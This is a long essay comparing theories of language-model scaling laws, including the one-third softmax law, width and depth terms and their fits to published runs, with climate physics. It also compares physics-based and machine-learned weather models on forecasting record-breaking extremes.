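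The layers might instead be small steps along a smooth path, in which case the loss should fall as 1/ℓ³ once training is complete. Liu and colleagues produced both results in small networks trained to imitate a network with 128 layers. The exponent rose from about 1 to 3 during training when those 128 layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, but stayed near 1 when they were independent. In real models, successive corrections point in nearly unrelated directions, which fits averaging better than a smooth path.

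A fit to about 200 of Hoffmann's runs gave an exponent for depth of 1.2 ± 0.3. That rules out an exponent of 3 but is too imprecise to establish that it is exactly 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same result.

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that layers do the same job because of *attention*, the step in which a model scores the other tokens for relevance and combines information from them. Language models convert the scores to weights with a nonlinear function, which lets one or two tokens get nearly all the weight. In *linear* attention, the weights are proportional to the scores.

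Peng and colleagues gave networks with linear and nonlinear attention a set of labelled examples and had them find the two most similar to a new input and average their labels. Networks with linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With nonlinear attention, the loss kept falling towards its floor as the number of layers ℓ grew, roughly as 1/ℓ, for every data spectrum they tried. The floor came from errors that all the layers shared, which averaging across layers can't remove.

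Linear attention did give a power law in depth on an easier task, copying the label of the closest example, and the exponent depended on the data's spectrum. So the spectral theories may be right about linear networks but not about language models. But Peng and colleagues studied networks much simpler than language models, and they caution that their mechanism may not be the dominant one in practice.

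### Softmax and the one-third law

A language model's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, s, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

A token gets a probability near 1 only if its score is well above all the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, show that this slows training in a predictable way when most of the probability belongs on a few tokens. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, derive the same exponent for a simple classifier, and their version is easier to picture:

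1. Suppose the network already ranks the options well, and training mainly multiplies all its scores by a growing factor, b. The network is unsure only when its top two scores are within about 1 of each other. As b grows, the share of such cases shrinks as 1/b. Nearly all the loss comes from them, so the loss is proportional to 1/b.
2. Training increases b at a rate proportional to the steepness of the loss curve. The curve 1/b has a steepness of 1/b², so b grows ever more slowly.
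3. If b grows at a rate proportional to 1/b², then b³ grows in proportion to training time, τ. This makes b proportional to τ^(1/3) and the loss proportional to τ^(−1/3).

Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. Training for eight times as long halves this part of the loss, regardless of how often different words or skills appear in the data.

The law applies only while the scores are large but still far smaller than the target probabilities require. As the scores get closer to the target, the loss should fall faster than a power law. Liu and colleagues estimate that, in a simplified model, the scores need a spread of about 4.55 for the law to begin and at least 6.87 to match real text. The law could therefore hold over only a narrow range, which makes tests on real models more convincing than this estimate.

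The researchers measured the losses of Pythia models at successive points in training. When they subtracted each model's fitted final loss, the curves for different model sizes coincided after an early phase, and the exponents were close to one third. OLMo, another open family, gave similar results.

One observation doesn't fit the derivation. In the Pythia models, the spread of the scores stopped growing partway through training, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues think the later progress came from changes in the parameters' direction rather than their size. They saw the same thing in small networks but can't yet derive it.

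Kühn and colleagues assume that every input has exactly one right answer, and warn that uncertain answers can hide the effect. This is a serious concern for language, since most sentences could continue in several ways. They also find that with a constant learning rate, the loss and the error rate both fall with an exponent of one third. Gradually lowering the learning rate raises the exponent for the error rate towards one half but makes the loss fall more slowly.

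### One formula from three mechanisms

Liu and Gore add the three effects together:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

L₀ is the irreducible loss and each c is a coefficient. They propose that current language models form a universality class, in which the data and design details change the coefficients but not the exponents. They argue for the sum on general grounds instead of deriving it, and expect it to be accurate only for large, well-trained models.

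The more familiar scaling laws follow from this formula:

- **Model size.** A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ), so width and depth should grow in proportion. N then grows as m³, which means that m and ℓ both grow as N^(1/3) and both terms fall as N^(−1/3).
- **Data.** In a single pass through fresh text, with a constant learning rate and batch size, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, D. The training term therefore falls as D^(−1/3).
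- **Compute.** Because the two exponents are equal, the best split of C = 6ND makes N and D each grow as C^(1/2). The loss above the floor then falls as C^(−1/6).

Halving the loss above the floor would take 2⁶ = 64 times the compute, compared with about 90 times under Hoffmann's published constants. When compute is split optimally, limited training accounts for half of the loss above the floor, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

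An exponent of one third for model size doesn't prove that these mechanisms are responsible, because an earlier theory implies it too. *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats a task as a set of subtasks that compete for a network's neurons. In small experiments, the loss on each subtask was inversely proportional to its number of neurons, and each subtask kept the same share as the network grew. If that makes the total loss proportional to 1/width, and depth grows in proportion to width, the exponent for model size is one third. According to the 2025 superposition paper, however, this model mainly describes networks with more capacity than their task needs.

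The combined theory also suggests that a different network design could change the exponents. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu hopes for designs whose layers build on one another and that narrow down the vocabulary before choosing a token. In the best case, the exponent for compute would rise from 1/6 to 1/2, so halving the loss above the floor would take only four times the compute. Nobody has yet shown that such a design is possible.

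### How well does it fit?

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three sets of models with the exponents fixed in advance. As a check, they also let the exponents vary.

| | Pythia | Hoffmann's runs | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | 8 models, 13 points in training | 235 of 245 runs | 324 of 404 runs |
| Exponent for width (theory: 1) | – | 0.87 ± 0.06 | – |
| Exponent for depth (theory: 1) | – | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
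| Exponent for model size (theory: 0.33) | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Exponent for time or data (theory: 0.33) | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Best tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

Most of these exponents are near the predicted values, which is impressive for a theory that fixes them in advance. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the version with one term for size and one for data gives

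L = 1.762 + 374/N^(1/3) + 1,076/D^(1/3) = 1.762 + 0.091 + 0.096 = 1.949

This lies between the 1.937 of Hoffmann's published formula and the 1.974 of Besiroglu's refit, although it has three fitted constants instead of five.

Liu and Gore concede that the Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to test the effects of width and depth well. They also note that width is always proportional to depth in the Farseer models, so no fit can separate the two effects. Finally, they acknowledge that they chose how many under-trained runs to exclude by minimizing the uncertainty in the fitted constants, which removed a fifth of the Farseer runs.

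The choice of runs affects the fitted exponent. The 2026 paper on depth used about 200 of Hoffmann's runs and got a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, while Liu and Gore used 235 and got 0.34 ± 0.01, so the stated margins don't include the uncertainty from choosing runs. The Farseer exponent for model size is also below one third, by about three times its margin. The close fit to C^(−1/6) is not an independent test, because Liu and Gore used curves that already assumed exponents of one third to find the best loss at each compute level.

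Even if the exponents are fixed, developers have to fit the coefficients, and small errors in these can matter. The best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the size coefficient. For Hoffmann's runs, this number is 36 when width and depth have separate terms, but the constants in the formula above give 24.

### One third everywhere, or a different exponent for each text?

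Cagnetta's theory from the last section predicts a data exponent of 0.14 for WikiText and 0.19 for TinyStories, both far below one third. For WikiText, ten times as much text would cut the loss above the floor by 28%, compared with 54% under the one-third law.

The two theories may describe different kinds of training. Cagnetta and colleagues study models large enough, and trained long enough, that only the amount of text limits them. The one-third law describes a single pass through plentiful text, where training ends before the model has finished sharpening its predictions. Liu and Gore suggest another division, by stage of training, in which the exponent depends on the data early on, when predictions are still vague, and becomes one third later.

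That order is hard to accept if both limits apply to the same run. A model that sees each text once has limited data as well as limited training time. If the two contributions to the loss add, the one that falls more slowly must eventually dominate. Suppose each contributes 0.1 at some amount of text, with an exponent of 0.15 for limited data and one third for limited training. With 1,000 times as much text, limited data would contribute 0.035 and limited training only 0.01. A forecaster who applied the one-third law to the whole loss would expect 0.02 instead of 0.045. When fitting runs over a short range, a forecaster could mistake the slow term for part of the floor, so the good fits to existing runs don't rule this out.

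The two theories also lead to different advice. Liu and Gore argue that developers are short of training steps, not text, and could reuse text once they have enough of good quality. If the amount of text sets the limit, repeating it can't replace new text for long. The diminishing returns from repeated data described earlier support the second view, at least for small datasets.

Barkeshli's experiments don't fit either theory neatly. They used a single pass, yet the data exponents ranged from 0.41 to 0.75. Liu and Gore could reply that the random walks and the simplest artificial text are too unpredictable for the one-third law to apply. The web-page results are harder to explain, because the exponent was 0.41 with one set of training choices and 0.51 with another. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's runs one model size at a time, most data exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6.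 Their fits were sensitive to the range of runs they included.

They varied the width of their networks but not the depth, so their exponents for model size are a less direct test. With depth fixed, N grows no faster than m², so the inverse-width law predicts an exponent of at least one half, not one third. For web pages they measured 0.50 and 0.35 with the two sets of training choices. This difference is hard to explain if the data alone set the exponent, or if every transformer has the same exponent.

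A better experiment would use two artificial languages, since researchers can already build hierarchical ones in which the two quantities in Cagnetta's formula vary separately. One language could have a predicted data exponent of 0.15 and the other 0.5, with next-token probabilities as sharply peaked as those of real text. If the researchers also knew each language's exact unpredictability, they would not have to estimate the floor from the fit. They would train the same large network on both, making a single pass through different amounts of text. The possible results are easy to tell apart:

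| If the exponent comes from | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| The data alone | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Softmax alone | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both, with contributions that add | Falls towards 0.15 | Falls towards 0.33 |

Each run in a second set would train repeatedly on a fixed amount of text until the loss on new text stopped improving. If Cagnetta's theory is right about limited data, the best losses should then scale with exponents of 0.15 and 0.5, whatever the single-pass runs show. The single-pass runs would need to cover several factors of ten in the amount of text, because a slow term that starts small might not appear over a narrower range.

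## What does climate physics have that theories of scaling lack?

Even if the experiment with two artificial languages showed which theory of scaling was right, developers would still know less about loss than climate scientists know about warming. Warming projections rest on a conservation law, constants measured for other purposes, and a formula that predates any measured warming. The physics has also predicted effects nobody had seen, and its formulas have known limits.

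No theory of scaling has a conservation law for loss, and all the theories in the table came after researchers had measured the power law. The theories differ more on the other three points.

| Theory | Constants measured independently? | New effect predicted | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and energy balance | Forcing yes, feedbacks partly | Cooling of the stratosphere | Logarithm holds from 4 to 4,096 parts per million |
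| Dimension of the data | Yes, but a poor match for language | Exponent changes with the scoring rule (confirmed in small networks) | One resource must be scarce |
| Spectrum of the data | Partly | Loss levels off once the model outgrows the data's hidden features | Nobody knows where that point is |
| Separate skills | Too roughly to test | Data exponent below size exponent (wrong in two of three fits) | None given |
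| Percolation | No | Specific exponents (confirmed only on simulated data) | Data must be near the critical density |
| Statistics of text | One of two | Curves for different context lengths coincide (largely confirmed) | Fails for shallow networks |
| Softmax, width and depth | Exponents derived, coefficients fitted | A relation between exponents (confirmed in a one-layer network) | Predictions must be sharply peaked |

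### A conservation law and a known form

Networks have conserved quantities. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by one parameter, w₁, and the result by another, w₂. Its loss depends only on the product w₁w₂. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to that product and η is the learning rate, each training step subtracts ηgw₂ from w₁ and ηgw₁ from w₂. The step therefore multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²g². When the steps are very small, this difference stays nearly constant throughout training.

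Simon and colleagues trace conserved quantities such as w₁² − w₂² to symmetries, as physicists do with energy. In this case, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. They list similar symmetries in attention and softmax. But a developer can't work out from w₁² − w₂² how low the loss will go, whereas conservation of energy applies directly to what a climate scientist wants to forecast, because absorbed sunlight that doesn't leave the planet must warm something.

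Theorists expected a power law before anyone had measured one across many tasks, but most of the exponents they predicted were far too large. Arrhenius had his logarithmic rule for warming from carbon dioxide before anyone had detected such warming.

### Constants from somewhere else

The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues comes closest to having independent constants for a real language model, although one of them, γ, was estimated from the losses of trained models. They mention an earlier estimate of γ, 0.23, that used file compression instead of a neural network. With that value and their β for WikiText, the formula gives an exponent of 0.12, below the 0.147 to 0.161 in their trained models. The mismatch doesn't refute the theory, because the earlier estimate used different text, mostly news, and characters instead of tokens. But it does mean that developers have nothing like the laboratory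 spectrum of carbon dioxide, which anyone can look up and use.

Theorists can derive more about scaling in simpler models. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study a model that predicts each token from only the one before. They derive its loss from its width, the vocabulary size and the exponent in Zipf's law, and the curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. But they still describe first-principles explanations of scaling as limited "even in simple settings".

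### Predicting something new

Manabe's models predicted in the 1960s that the stratosphere would cool. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A New Study Explains How Carbon Dioxide Cools the Upper Atmosphere* puts the cooling since the mid-1980s at roughly 2°C, more than ten times what would have occurred without human emissions of carbon dioxide.

The full explanation took much longer. Cohen, Pincus and Polvani (2026), in *Stratospheric cooling and amplification of radiative forcing with rising carbon dioxide*, note that the mechanisms behind the size and vertical pattern of the cooling had not been clear, and attribute both mainly to how carbon dioxide's absorption strength varies across the spectrum. Jeevanjee (2026), in a commentary on their paper, takes the result as a sign that the large-scale effects of carbon dioxide are well understood. The case also shows that a model built on the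 right physics can give a correct prediction decades before anyone can explain the result simply.

The best candidate for a new prediction about scaling comes from *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026). An *optimizer* is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the parameters. The derivation of the one-third law assumed the simplest optimizer, SGD, but developers mostly use others, such as Adam.

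Lee and colleagues trained a one-layer network, with 32 inputs and 128 possible answers, to imitate another network. They split its loss into a part due to scores that are too small and a part due to parameters pointing in the wrong direction. With SGD, the two parts fell as power laws in training time, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33. With Adam, the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08, so no single power law described the total.

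Their analysis predicts that twice the first exponent plus the second equals 1 for any optimizer. The measured sum is 1.03 for SGD and 1.04 for Adam, and five other optimizers also fit the relation to within a few percent. The relation implies that if a developer tunes the learning rate for each amount of data, the best loss falls with an exponent of one third. The measured exponent was 0.341 for both SGD and Adam.

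This is a real success because the relation has no fitted constants. But Lee and colleagues developed the analysis to explain what they had seen with SGD and Adam, so only the results for the other five optimizers test it. Nobody has yet shown that it holds in a full language model.

### Knowing where it stops

Liu and Gore concede that nobody knows what separates one universality class from another. But they expect some new designs to stay within the current class, including looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers more than once. Looping should change the coefficients but not the exponents.

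Some evidence already counts against this. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites a comparison in which a looped model improved faster with compute than an ordinary one. The two models also differed in width and in their attention layers, so looping may not be the cause. The experiments in Wang's survey give mixed results. Building the right symmetries into models of the forces between atoms changed the exponents, while several changes to language models altered only the coefficients.

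A developer considering a new design can't look up whether the old scaling exponent still applies. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that an exponent can depend even on how someone prepares the data, and that scaling laws lack the centuries of precise evidence behind physical laws.

### Aren't the equations of training already known?

By one standard, researchers understand deep learning better than the climate. Simon and colleagues point out that a network's training equations are explicit and that an experimenter can record every parameter at every step. Climate scientists had to work out their equations from observations, and they have few thermometers in the deep ocean. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay on their paper, argues that deep learning researchers start with the deepest law, whereas physicists usually find a special case first, as Newton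 did before Einstein.

However, exact equations don't help a forecaster much if solving them means doing the training. Each step in Marin's large run started from the parameters that the previous step had produced, so a computer has to perform all 74,883 steps, about 10²³ operations, to get the final loss from the equations.

A forecaster needs a short description that follows from the equations and leaves out nearly all the detail. Energy balance provides one for the climate. The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, but ΔT = ΔF/λ has only three quantities. Physicists could derive it without tracking the molecules, because energy is conserved whatever the molecules do. Theorists haven't found a similarly short description that connects a language model's training equations to its loss.

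Climate scientists can't solve their full equations either, and λ depends on clouds that their models can't resolve. Held (2005), in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, wrote that his field had not closed the gap between its comprehensive models and its idealised ones. Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, describes the problem as a choice between idealised models that people can sometimes understand thoroughly and full models too complex for anyone to understand completely.

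Held's remedy was a hierarchy of models, each slightly more complex than the last, so that researchers can see what each addition does. Climate scientists already have the lower levels. They can start with a single emission height, move to Manabe's column of air, and then add winds and oceans, using the same energy balance at each level. Scaling theorists also have many simple models, but they disagree about which one resembles a language model. The contrast between the two fields is strongest for carbon dioxide's forcing and much weaker for the feedbacks.

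### The case that a theory will come

Simon and colleagues are optimistic, although they judged in April 2026 that no framework could robustly predict exponents in advance across realistic settings. They list predicting exponents among ten open problems and call it a decisive test for any theory of scaling. One reason, according to *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, is that an exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the network and the training method all at once.

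A theory can still predict a single exponent correctly for the wrong reason. The one-third law was originally explained by the softmax in a network's last layer. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in language models the scores in some attention layers, not those in the last layer, grow at about the expected rate. If that is right, the exponent was correct but the original explanation was at least incomplete. Predicting how an exponent changes from one text or network to another would be a harder test. Simon and colleagues also note that the measured exponents don't look like simple fractions, which is hard to reconcile with a universal value of one third.

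Their optimism rests on five kinds of evidence: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of the training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share. One empirical law already has a good explanation. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped like a parabola. If its curvature is h and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. When h is above 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. In 2021, researchers who used all the training data at each step found that the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and stays there. The next year, others showed that overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, which keeps the curvature from rising further.

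The most useful result from the theory of very wide networks is a rule for rescaling the learning rate as a model gets wider, which lets developers tune it on a small model and use it on a large one. *Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, argues that the theory has mostly reproduced what experimenters already knew and that engineers have not found it useful for large language models. The review accepts the learning-rate rule as an exception but argues that experiments or simple models could have led to it.

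Simon and colleagues reply to several other doubts:

- **Theorists have tried for decades.** The networks worth explaining are recent, experiments are now quick, and other sciences also took decades.
- **Language models are too complex.** A theory of one part, such as the learning rate, can be useful without a theory of the whole.
- **The real need is a theory of data.** They agree that one is necessary, along with a theory of how networks learn from data.
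- **AI will work it out first.** They think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve the problem, and they want people to understand the systems they oversee.

The first two replies show that a theory is possible, but not that one is near. The last reply looks weaker than it did in April because AI has since solved open mathematics problems, although an explanation found by AI would be just as useful to forecasters.

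### Laws that came before their explanations

Simon and colleagues also cite the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm as precedents. In each case, the later explanation showed where the law fails.

Newton's version of Kepler's law uses the combined mass of the Sun and the planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so it completes its 12-year orbit about two days sooner than Kepler's formula gives.

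Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that halving the volume of a trapped gas doubles its pressure. Physicists later explained pressure as the effect of molecules hitting the walls, which they do twice as often in half the space. This assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions. For a fixed number of molecules (one mole),

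(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. The constant b allows for the molecules' size and a for their attraction. If someone squeezes carbon dioxide at 27°C and normal pressure into a twenty-fifth of its volume, this formula gives about 22.6 times the pressure, not 25. Boyle had compressed air to only about four atmospheres, where the error is around 0.1%, too small for him to detect.

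Georg Ohm found in 1827 that the current through a metal is proportional to the voltage. Electrons in a wire move randomly at high speeds, and the voltage adds a slow drift, typically less than a millimetre a second. The drift is too slow to affect how often electrons collide, so doubling the voltage doubles the drift speed. In the smallest transistors, the electric field is strong enough to change the collisions, and the current no longer rises in proportion to the voltage.

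These examples all turned out to have a mechanism behind them. Eighteenth-century astronomers also had the Titius–Bode law, as it is now called, which put the planets at (0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ) times Earth's distance from the Sun. It fitted the known planets from Venus outwards, apart from a gap at 2.8. Herschel then found Uranus at 19.2, close to the predicted 19.6, and the asteroid Ceres, discovered in 1801, lay in the gap. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was at 30.1 instead of the predicted 38.8. The two successful predictions had not shown that the formula reflected any law of nature. Accurate forecasts of loss are better evidence because they are more precise and developers can repeat them, but they can't show by themselves how far a scaling law will hold.

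### Explaining loss does not explain ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often combine. The weak claim is that loss falls as a power law with compute, which an experiment could disprove. The strong claim is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. They call the weak claim uninteresting on its own, since people care about loss mainly because of what it might imply about ability.

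They are right about the vague version of the strong claim, but a developer can make the claim precise by naming a test and predicting the score in advance. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's programming ability, and its prediction was partly right.

A deeper difficulty is that power laws appear in models with no interesting abilities, such as the random-feature network of Maloney and colleagues and the transformer that Barkeshli and colleagues trained on random walks. Whatever explains those power laws can't also explain how a language model writes a program or proves a theorem, which must depend on further structure in the text and on what the network learns from it.

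Climate scientists face a milder version of this problem. Energy balance gives the planet's average warming but not the change in rainfall over Spain, which also depends on winds, oceans and mountains. Scientists can add these effects to a larger model based on the same physics. AI developers have no equivalent way to predict a model's abilities from its forecast loss, so they fit a separate curve for each test.

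## Does knowing the mechanism make a forecast more reliable outside the observed range?

The standard formula for carbon dioxide's forcing, 5.35 ln(C/280), gives zero at 280 parts per million and 2.17 watts per square metre at 420, roughly the pre-industrial concentration and a recent one. An analyst who knew nothing about absorption bands might draw a straight line through these two points, which would rise by 0.0155 watts per square metre for each extra part per million.

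| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Straight line (W/m²) | Logarithmic formula (W/m²) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 1.01 | 1.12 | −0.11 |
| 420 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0 |
| 560 | 4.34 | 3.71 | +0.63 |
| 840 | 8.68 | 5.88 | +2.80 |
| 1,120 | 13.0 | 7.4 | +5.6 |

Between 280 and 420 parts per million, the line stays within 0.11 watts per square metre of the formula. Using the IPCC's transient climate response, that is a difference of about 0.05°C, less than global temperature usually changes from one year to the next. The analyst therefore couldn't use the temperature record to choose between the two curves. At 1,120 parts per million, the line overstates the forcing by three quarters. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, the line gives 10.5°C of eventual warming and the formula gives 6°C.

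This example assumes the physics is right, so it only illustrates how knowing a mechanism could help. To test whether it does help, we need physics-based and fitted forecasts of the same events outside the range of past data.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting comes closest to such a test. A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere, uses the equations of motion to calculate its state a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation to forecast further ahead. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state several hours ahead from its current state.

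*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares five learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models are Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, operational versions of both, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai.

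The researchers divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all of the models' training data. Any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

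Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most *lead times* (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three main learned models forecast wind better. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest typical error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The ranking was the same for the 2018 records.

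The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts. A hard cap at the old heat record would make the error grow by one degree for every degree above that record. HRES underestimated large heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

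In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke explains that neural networks struggle beyond the range of their training data, while the laws of physics still hold in conditions nobody has observed. However, the learned models are not entirely independent of physics, because they were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an earlier version of ECMWF's physics-based model.

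### Was it a fair test?

Developers trained these learned models to minimize squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on certain days the temperature is equally likely to reach 36, 39 or 42°C, and that the old record is 41°C. The best forecast is then 39°C, which is 3°C too low on the days that set a record. A forecaster who always said 41°C would be only 1°C too low on those days, but would have a larger root-mean-square error over all the days (3.2°C instead of 2.4°C).

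Selecting cases with more extreme outcomes makes even a perfect forecast of the average look worse, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. This could explain part of the apparent cap. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by repeating the comparison on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated each model's single forecasts, converting them into probabilities based on what had happened when the model gave higher or lower values. A model that always runs 3°C low on the hottest days is not penalized, as long as its highest forecasts still come before the highest temperatures. After recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time. But the paper fitted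 the probabilities to the same year it scored, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, and a forecaster could not have used all of it at the time. The paper also mentions a parallel study of 2022 in which all the models started from the same data, and HRES did best at short lead times even after recalibration.

The comparison also depends on the reference data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, the centre's best estimate of current conditions. Only 317,268 were in both. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid. The learned models forecast temperature records better than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but worse when the operational analysis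 was. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The original result is therefore more secure for wind than for temperature.

### Newer learned models

The models in the original test belong to an "older generation", as Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University points out in Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026). Newer models produce an *ensemble*, a set of several dozen possible forecasts, so they don't have to average the possibilities into one. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022, at lead times from half a day to five days.

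| | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Typical error of the average forecast on records (°C) | 2.8–4.1 | 1.4–2.9 | 1.4–2.9 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Improvement over the physics ensemble in the probability score for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

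The learned models clearly beat the uncorrected physics ensemble. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its temperature record, every physics forecast made 36 or 12 hours earlier was too cool, while WeatherGen in particular gave a substantial chance of a temperature near the one observed.

A simple statistical correction that adds no physics removed most of the physics ensemble's misses. It adjusts only the average and spread of the forecasts at each place, using the ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019. The original forecasts had therefore mainly been too narrowly spread and too cool near the ground. Knowing the equations of motion did not prevent these errors. The learned models still gave better probabilities than the corrected ensemble.

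The learned models' lead over the uncorrected ensemble was smaller when Wessel and colleagues used readings from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records were hotter than every learned forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble. The results show that the learned forecasts of record heat are currently no worse than the physics-based ones, but the researchers say this doesn't rule out a weakness in extrapolation.

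Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the old records, measuring the margin in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes for the month. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics ensemble at the old heat record, and 55 to 62% better at two standard deviations above it. The weather passed the higher threshold in only 28 cases, and the physics ensemble had forecast more than eight times that many. The learned models got most of their advantage by avoiding false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's, so the learned models' better scores don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that they do worse as the margin grows. For wind, most of the learned models lost their advantage at high thresholds and long lead times, or never had one.

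Tropical cyclones give a similarly mixed result. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast a storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated the strongest winds. Better training data may fix this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and forecast storm intensity better than specialised physics-based models.

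### What the learned models had already seen

Record-breaking weather in one place may be ordinary in another. A machine-learning model trained on global data might therefore forecast a local record without extrapolating, so researchers need to control the training data to test extrapolation.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on different selections of past weather, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class. The air pressure at the centre of each storm fell below 970 hectopascals, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

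| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3 to 5 storms removed worldwide | Pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean basin only | Many storms in that basin well below 970 hectopascals |

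The model trained without strong tropical storms forecast ordinary weather as well as the others, so its average score didn't reveal the failure. When the researchers started it from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Its training data did include storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these get their energy in a different way, and training on them didn't help the model forecast strong tropical storms.

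*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined the April 2024 flood in Dubai. About 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, nearly twice the maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi forecast less than 33. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

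Sun and colleagues attribute the successes to *translocation*, their term for the models learning from similar storms with as much rain in other parts of the world. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have tested this more directly, but it was too expensive.

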